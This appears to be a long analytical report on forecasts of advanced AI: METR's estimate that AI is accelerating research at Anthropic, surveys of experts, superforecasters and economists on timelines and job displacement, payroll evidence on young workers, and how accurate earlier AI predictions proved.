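Few people can check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the report harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to speed up. The magazine Mother Jones adds that METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, and that during the project Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR takes no money from AI companies, and says that under its new rules anyone who received such an offer would have to step aside.

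The measurement is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's own reservations that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a machine can mark, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi finds METR's conclusion unsurprising. He says the publicly released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but he rejects that reading because of the unreleased models.

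The evidence hardest to reconcile with METR's estimate comes from OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data later in November and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Its staff still valued AI's help highly, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, or METR's estimate may be too high, but it is difficult to tell which without the redacted evidence.

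Any error in METR's estimate carries over to the AI Futures forecast. If Anthropic's true pace is 1.3 times normal, which METR would not find surprising, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24. The forecast also relies on simulated futures filtered to match a result that the model gave a very low probability. Either the estimate is too high, or the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research. If the model was wrong, the few futures that matched aren't a reliable guide to the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but could not reach strong conclusions. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

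Other forecasters who take the acceleration seriously are less sure of the year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two in his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). In February, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR says it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion.

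METR's report is good evidence that AI is now speeding up research at one company, but it gives little reason to prefer 2027 to 2030. The evidence for the date is a year of data from that company, extrapolated by people who had to revise their model to fit the data.

### Who still thinks it is a long way off

Each date below is the one by which a group gives its milestone a 50% chance of being reached, unless the table gives another basis. The milestones differ so much that a later date doesn't always mean a more cautious group.

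| Group | When asked | Milestone | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors (2017) | Jan–Feb 2017 | Human-level machines | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Robotics experts | Jan–Feb 2017 | Human-level machines | As above | 2065 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | Jan–Feb 2017 | Human-level machines | As above | 2039 |
| ESPAI researchers | Dec 2024 | HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
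| ESPAI researchers | Dec 2024 | FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |
| Heads of three AI companies | By April 2025 | AGI | Varies by speaker | Within five years (prediction) |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI | 90% of tasks in every non-physical job, better than a top-tenth professional, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
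| Cybernews respondents | Oct 2026 | AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a trained person | About 2029 |
| AI Futures authors | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A firm would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | 2027 |

"A long way off" still describes the forecasts of the LEAP experts and superforecasters, who expect AGI in two decades or more and see a one in five chance that it won't come this century. It also fits the answers ESPAI's researchers give when AI Impacts asks about occupations. When asked about tasks, they give a date 16 years away, which is distant for a politician but well within the career of a 40-year-old bookkeeper. The phrase doesn't fit the views of the company heads, AI Futures, or about two thirds of the people Cybernews polled.

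People closer to the leading companies tend to give earlier dates. This may be because they know more, because they have more to gain from sounding confident, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work there. The early dates are also mostly for easier milestones, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to who was asked.

The groups also disagree about which work AI will take over first. ESPAI's respondents have put AI research decades after truck driving and shop work. AI Futures expects machines to take over AI research before most other jobs, and then to use that research to build machines that can do the rest. Someone who accepts that order has little reason to trust a date based on how hard it is to automate surgery or plumbing today. ESPAI and LEAP both collected their answers before METR's report came out, so it isn't yet known whether the report has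 changed their respondents' minds.

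## From capable machines to lost jobs: the delay experts expect

An expert can expect most adults to still be in the labor force two decades after machines outdo people at most work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the median economist forecast that 55% of American adults would have a job or be looking for one in 2050, compared with about 62% today.

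Dates such as ESPAI's 2042 don't include this delay, because the survey's questions are about feasibility rather than adoption. Someone who calls displacement distant may therefore expect capable machines soon and job losses much later.

### What could hold displacement up

If software that could run the plumbing-parts wholesaler's whole accounts office went on sale tomorrow, his six staff might still keep their jobs for years.

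The software may be unreliable. If it gets 95 invoices in 100 right and nobody can tell which five are wrong, a bookkeeper still has to check all 100. The wholesaler might buy it anyway, so poor reliability delays her dismissal more than it delays the purchase.

Cost delays displacement mainly in small firms. Software priced at £30,000 is a bargain for a wholesaler, but a café that pays a part-time bookkeeper £6,000 will wait for the price to fall.

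The surveys already allow for much of this. HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability as achieved only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. Anyone who expects a long delay after those milestones therefore needs reasons other than cost or performance.

One cause of the delay is the need to reorganize. The wholesaler's sales team phones the accounts office to ask whether a builder is good for another £5,000 of credit, and the warehouse phones when a delivery is short. Until somebody redesigns those routines, the firm pays for both the software and the staff.

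Law and liability delay handing decisions over to AI. Somebody has to take responsibility for a wrong tax return, and if neither the vendor nor an insurer will, the wholesaler needs an accountant to sign the return, which saves only one job out of six.

Customer preference could protect some jobs indefinitely. Researchers rate teaching as highly exposed to AI, but Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts about American jobs, predicts only a mild decline in the number of teachers by 2035. The forecasters think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Work such as matching invoices lacks this protection because customers don't care who does it.

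New tasks delay the point when the bookkeeper can't find another job, though they don't save her old one. For example, she might settle disputes that the software can't, but such work offers little protection once HLMI exists.

### Electric motors and AI agents

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divided the path from AI research to economic change into four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Models gain abilities, companies turn those abilities into products, early users experiment with the products, and finally firms and institutions reorganize around them. He expects the last stage to take decades, longer than any of the others, and says it has barely begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI relatively early.

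Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing that engine with electric power, which didn't work well. The gains came when they used electricity's portability to rebuild the factory around the assembly line. This took 40 years and changed how firms hired and trained people. Narayanan thinks companies that promise AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the early owners' mistake.

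He still expects future jobs to be radically different, and he compares AI's importance with that of the industrial revolution. He says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

But AI that can act for itself might do much of its own installation, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Given access to the wholesaler's records, it could learn his credit rules from ten years of invoices, connect itself to the warehouse system and run alongside the staff for a month to find its own mistakes. Work that would have taken consultants two years might then take a few weeks.

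New firms could also skip reorganization. A third wholesaler might open in the town with two people, a software subscription and no accounts office. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster whom Metaculus pays to explain his reasoning, expects AI-first companies to displace older ones in this way over several years. He expects AI to change the economy faster than almost any earlier technology, but he also points to photo-processing workers, whose jobs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their technology was already close to obsolete.

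Five years is still far shorter than 40. The reply seems strongest for offices like the wholesaler's, whose work is already digital, and much weaker for schools and hospitals. An AI agent can't change liability law, and an owner has to trust it a lot before he lets it reorganize his business. METR found that even Anthropic's researchers still use its models mainly as assistants.

### What economists forecast

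Karger and colleagues' working paper quantifies the delay. Its survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

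That is far more thought than most surveys get, and few experts were willing to give it. The team contacted 4,866, of whom 147 (3%) finished, and then dropped some who didn't meet its criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers. The Institute calls them "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

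Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by 2030. The table shows each group's average.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all five-day freelance software jobs; drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
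| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all paralegals and clerical workers | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI professionals gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. But the economists' forecasts for the economy are close to recent trends. In the next table, "expected" is the median economist's forecast with no scenario assumed, and "if rapid" is a forecast that assumes the rapid scenario.

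| United States | Recent | 2030 expected | 2030 if rapid | 2050 expected | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

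Part of the expected fall in labor force participation comes from an ageing population. Even if AI progress is slow, economists expect participation to drop from 62% to 59.2% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, they expect it to drop to 55%, another 4.2 points. Karger and colleagues apply those 4.2 points to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, get 11 million, and round down to 10 million jobs lost to AI.

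"Jobs lost" is a loose description of a fall in labor force participation, because the labor force includes people who are looking for work. A bookkeeper who loses her job and keeps applying for others remains in it. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, one point above their unconditional forecast. If they are right about both participation and unemployment, most of the people AI displaces will have stopped looking for work.

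The survey didn't ask about loss of influence, but these figures are also relevant to it. In the rapid scenario, the typical household is richer than today, but workers receive a smaller share of what the country produces and the richest tenth own more of it. That looks much more like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

AI professionals expected a bigger change than economists did in the rapid scenario. By 2050 they forecast growth of 5.3%, unemployment of 8% and a workers' share of 40%. But their forecast for participation, 54%, was just one point below the economists'. Neither group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI consider possible.

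Economists were far less sure about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest. The median economist saw a 10% chance that labor force participation would be 45.5% or less in 2050, which would take tens of millions of people out of the labor force. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%.

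Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts much as Narayanan does, by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may also have anchored people to historical data by displaying it prominently. Such anchoring is a serious worry when people are forecasting something without precedent.

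### Disagreement about the machines or about their effects

Economists can expect different futures because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they mostly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (how widely they spread). They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth.

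| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2) and B expects 2.8%, mainly because they disagree about how likely the machines are. If B adopted A's 40% but kept his own growth figures, he would expect 3.8%, which would close most of the gap. If he adopted A's growth figures but kept his 10%, he would expect 2.6%, which would widen it.

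To calculate the variance, we also need their uncertainty about growth within each scenario. Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Pooling the two forecasters gives a 25% chance of rapid progress. A put four times as much probability on it as B, so A's growth figure gets four times the weight, and pooled growth in the rapid scenario is 7.6%. Weighting in the same way gives 2.24% otherwise, a difference of 5.36 points. The variance then has four parts:

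- **Disagreement about AI progress.** Each forecaster's chance of rapid progress is 15 points from the average: 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.
- **Disagreement about effects.** Their growth figures differ by 2 points if progress is rapid and 0.4 otherwise: 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.
- **Each person's doubt about AI progress.** Neither is certain which scenario will happen: 5.36² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 4.74.
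- **Each person's doubt about effects.** Neither is certain of growth within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

The total is 6.05. The next table shows each part as a share of the total, first for A and B and then for the real economists.

| Share of variance | A and B | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
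| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16% | 12% | 40% |
| Own doubt about AI progress | 78% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Own doubt about effects | 8% | 79% | 85% | 57% |

Unlike A and B, real economists disagree far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about which level AI will reach. Most of the spread in their forecasts, though, comes from each economist's uncertainty about his or her own forecast rather than from disagreement among economists.

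A comparison with LEAP supports this. In February 2026, the median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the figure in Karger and colleagues' sample, yet the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both groups. The higher probability makes little difference because economists expected growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Moving 14 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid therefore raises the average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

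The result for 2050 is harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Suppose two economists both expect slow progress until then, but one thinks machines will be able to do every task by 2042 and the other thinks they never will. They disagree about AI's progress, but the calculation treats this as disagreement about its effects. This could distort the 2050 result a great deal, since ESPAI's date for HLMI and LEAP's date for AGI both fall between 2030 and 2050.

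The "effects" category also covers more than AI. About four fifths of the disagreement about participation in 2050 is within the slow and moderate scenarios, partly because economists consider those the most likely. Some of that disagreement may be about retirement and immigration. Economists therefore disagree mainly about the economy rather than the speed of AI progress for 2030, as Karger and colleagues conclude, but their method can't settle whether the same is true for 2050.

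### Other forecasts about work

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of 339 experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who expected 10%, up from an estimated 3% in 2024, and 24% in the rapid scenario. Under both forecasts, people would still do most of their work without AI in 2030.

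The share of work hours assisted by AI is a poor guide to displacement, however. If the wholesaler's six staff work equal hours and two use AI all the time, AI assists a third of the office's hours. If he then dismisses those two and has the software do their work alone, the share falls to zero.

Metaculus forecasts employment directly. On 18 October 2026, its median forecast was for US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projects growth of about 3% from 2025 to 2035.

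That total hides large differences between occupations. In the first round, Metaculus forecasters expected the most vulnerable occupations to shrink by 17% by 2035 and the least vulnerable to grow by 5%. They expected software developers and financial specialists to be among the biggest losers, and nurses to be among those who gained. They also expected unemployment among new graduates to rise from 6% to 12%.

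Only 41 forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, the question about total employment. Their median forecast was a fall of 4% by 2035, but one of the professionals, Ľuboš Saloky, expected a fall of about 11%.

Economists are split over the shorter term. In a survey of more than 100 US economists and labor-market experts for Indeed Hiring Lab, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect.

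The public was more pessimistic than AI experts about AI's effect on work in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of experts.

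Karger and colleagues did not find the same pessimism among the public. Their public respondents expected labor force participation of 60% in 2050, slightly above the economists' 58.3%. Pew asked for the direction of change, while Karger and colleagues asked for a number beside a chart of past values, so a person who is sure that AI will destroy jobs may still have given a figure close to today's.

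### What the payroll data show

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data up to June 2026 to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It finds no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen 11% in the more exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while it has grown 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

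Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff, as if the wholesaler kept all six of his staff but didn't replace the next one to leave. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to help with them. Base pay has barely changed.

It is less certain that AI is the cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the researchers don't regard their paper as definitive.

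SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes in a policy brief that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain. Karger and colleagues describe three studies with more mixed results. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it had little to do with whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing those workers directly, adopters should have cut back more. Davis found that employment in exposed American sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there haven't fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the mix of occupations.

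Only the Danish result seriously challenges the Stanford interpretation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found steady wages, and a decline confined to people in their early twenties could easily leave the national mix of occupations looking stable.

The evidence so far fits the economists' expectation of a slow start, but it can't show that slow adoption is the reason. Total employment would also hold up if today's AI weren't good enough to replace most workers. Metaculus reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026, which suggests that slow adoption is at least part of the explanation.

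The economists did less well at predicting where the effects would appear. Karger and colleagues asked them which occupations would grow by 2030, and their answers were unrelated to a standard measure of AI exposure. Using exposure scores from the same research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment has diverged between more and less exposed occupations. Many other things affect an occupation's growth, and the 2030 result is still years away. But if firms keep adjusting by not hiring, a 22-year-old looking for a first job in accounts will notice long before the bookkeepers who already work there, and total employment will be one of the last figures to show the change.

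## How earlier forecasts turned out, and the biases they show

It is too early to score forecasts for 2042, but since 2016 ESPAI's respondents have also predicted when AI will be able to do much narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay, and some of those dates have passed. In the first wave, reported by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave 20 of 32 such tasks a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, or by the middle of 2026.

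### The 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks against what AI developers had publicly shown by February 2023. The table lists his verdicts on seven of them, plus the date for truck driving, which the survey treated as an occupation.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
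| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | No |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not scored |
| Beat the best Go players after equally few practice games | 2034 | No |
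| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |

Only the forecast dates for poker and laundry had passed when Levermore scored the forecasts, so most of the "no" answers did not yet count as misses. Poker came roughly when researchers expected, laundry was late, and Python code was early.

For the Go milestone, respondents had to predict when a system would learn the game from as few matches as a person does. This was harder than beating a top player, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had already done when it defeated Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened. According to the survey's note, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life.

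All these dates are for when a system becomes feasible, whether or not any lab chooses to build it. Levermore could only check what somebody had done and disclosed, so he allowed labs a year to build each system, and he thinks he probably still undercounted. For example, Angry Birds, another game on the list, may not have interested anyone with a large budget.

The milestones don't cover general use, which is a further step. AI passed Levermore's test for writing simple Python code by early 2023, and Anthropic's models now write most of Anthropic's code, but most workers don't use AI every day. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. A few firms run them on fixed routes, but people still drive nearly all other trucks. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 also expected AI to be able to drive trucks later than 2027, the date given by the 2016 respondents.

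### How good the forecasts were overall

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, and estimated that the researchers' forecasts implied about nine. Some of his verdicts were close calls, and his 90% confidence interval for the true count is seven to fifteen. The researchers may therefore have slightly overestimated progress or greatly underestimated it.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore used the median answers of respondents who named years, and rounded the probability for early 2022 to 10%, 50% or 90%. His published verdicts then give this sum:

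| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Happened | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.5² = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 |

Dividing the total of 6.80 by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Levermore calls this a fairly good job, but it is less impressive given that a forecaster with no idea which milestones were easy would have scored 0.215 by guessing the overall pace correctly and giving every milestone a 30% chance.

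Still, the researchers did know something about the order. Randomly assigning the same forecasts to the milestones gives an average score of about 0.27. Levermore tried one random shuffle and got 0.31. His rounding also puts the researchers at a disadvantage, since it mostly lowers their probabilities.

Levermore then tested for an overall bias by changing every predicted time by the same factor. Multiplying the times by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. As a group, then, the 2016 respondents' forecasts for these tasks were neither too early nor too late.

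Their errors cancelled out, though. Four milestones they had given at least an even chance had not happened: laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes of play. Six they had given much lower odds had happened, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. According to Levermore, AI moved faster than researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The 2016 survey was about right on average, but it would have misled a bookkeeper about her own kind of work.

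### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

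| Test | What it covers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 500 by the experts' figures and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

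Test scores may also overstate AI's real ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that models often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A forecaster could therefore have judged AI's ability correctly and still underestimated its scores. This explanation is weaker for the Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. The gold-medal result doesn't settle ESPAI's Putnam milestone, because the Olympiad is for school students and the Putnam is for undergraduates. But it does make the 2050 date forecast in 2016 look decades too late.

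Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did on the tournament's climate questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

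Experts on both AI and climate expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. Although the two groups of experts were different people, the AI experts' greater accuracy may be due as much to specialists' enthusiasm as to special insight.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

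The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. They compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### Forecasts that events overtook within months

The Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has made the same kind of error more recently. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years earlier than forecast.

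That result was less dramatic than it sounds, because the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the Institute's post. The four leading models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. The experts had in effect forecast two correct answers for 2026, and GPT-5.2 alone solved five. They were clearly wrong, but a gain of a few problems is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

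In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

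The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few late respondents could have seen the result, which would make the medians overstate how well respondents could forecast. The jump also partly reflects METR's testing schedule, since a model already has its capabilities before METR tests it.

Early scoring reveals forecasts that were too low more easily than those that were too high. A single new model in May can show that a forecast for December 2026 was too low, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year is over. A list of forecasts already overtaken therefore makes forecasters look too cautious, and a fair count has to wait for the closing date.

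### Predictions that came too early

Older forecasts were generally too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Other well-known forecasts from before 1980 also gave dates that passed without human-level AI.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Sotala and others had searched for every prediction since Alan Turing's time, with funding from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The predictions varied widely, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from older ones that had already failed.

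They had expected a poor record because someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may do so only once and never find out whether the prediction was right. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next morning.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a half-serious claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They compared predicted dates with how long each predictor could expect to live, and the dates did not cluster near the ends of people's lives. Armstrong's blog post about the database, *AI timeline predictions*, considers a second stereotype, that predictors choose a date 20 to 30 years away so they can get credit for raising the subject and retire before anyone can check. Armstrong suspected that a shorter wait would be enough because people forget, and 15 to 25 years did fit the data better. This doesn't show that predictors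 were protecting themselves, since they may just have thought that a hard problem would take about one more generation of researchers.

The best-known finding, that experts do no better than anyone else, turned out to be unsound. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read their spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. With the mistake corrected, the database doesn't show whether experts know more than others about when AI will arrive.

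Such a database may also overrepresent enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Most of them apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's data counted the whole poll as one prediction, giving it the same weight as one enthusiast's remark to a reporter. People who volunteer a date in public are probably more excited about AI than their colleagues, so the familiar story that "AI experts always said twenty years" may describe only the more vocal experts.

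Modern surveys reduce this problem by contacting everyone on a list. Even so, the latest ESPAI forecast puts HLMI 18 years away, within the range common among the failed predictions, which is reason for a little caution. But the predicted wait has shrunk with every ESPAI wave, whereas it would have stayed the same if experts always said "about twenty years".

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. Its main lesson was that experts are too confident, sceptics as much as enthusiasts.

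### Which way the biases push

Question format and non-response affect a survey's forecast dates. The biases below come from how forecasters think, what they stand to gain, and how long results take to appear.

| Bias | Effect on dates | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting recent progress forward at a constant pace | Later while progress is accelerating, earlier after a brief burst | Indirect |
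| Thinking one's own work is hard to automate | Later | Suggestive |
| Commercial interest in sounding close to success | Earlier | Conjecture |
| Fear of looking foolish to colleagues | Later | Conjecture |
| Bold predictors speaking up more often | Earlier | One old poll |
| Readers relying on old fieldwork | Later, while forecasts are moving earlier | Direct |

**Recent progress.** Suppose AI could manage one-hour tasks six months ago and can manage two-hour tasks today. A forecaster who adds an hour every six months expects six-hour tasks in two years, while one who doubles the length every six months expects 32-hour tasks. If the length does keep doubling, the first forecaster will repeatedly underestimate progress.

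In 2016, about two thirds of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only about a tenth said it had been slower, but they may still have underestimated the acceleration. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The surveys were little more than a year apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. It was sensible to revise forecasts after those releases, and one year's revisions can't show whether researchers had been too slow to adjust before or overreacted afterwards.

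The tournament's simple trend rule did at least as well as the human forecasters, so extending a trend isn't always a mistake. But it is hard to choose which trend to extend.

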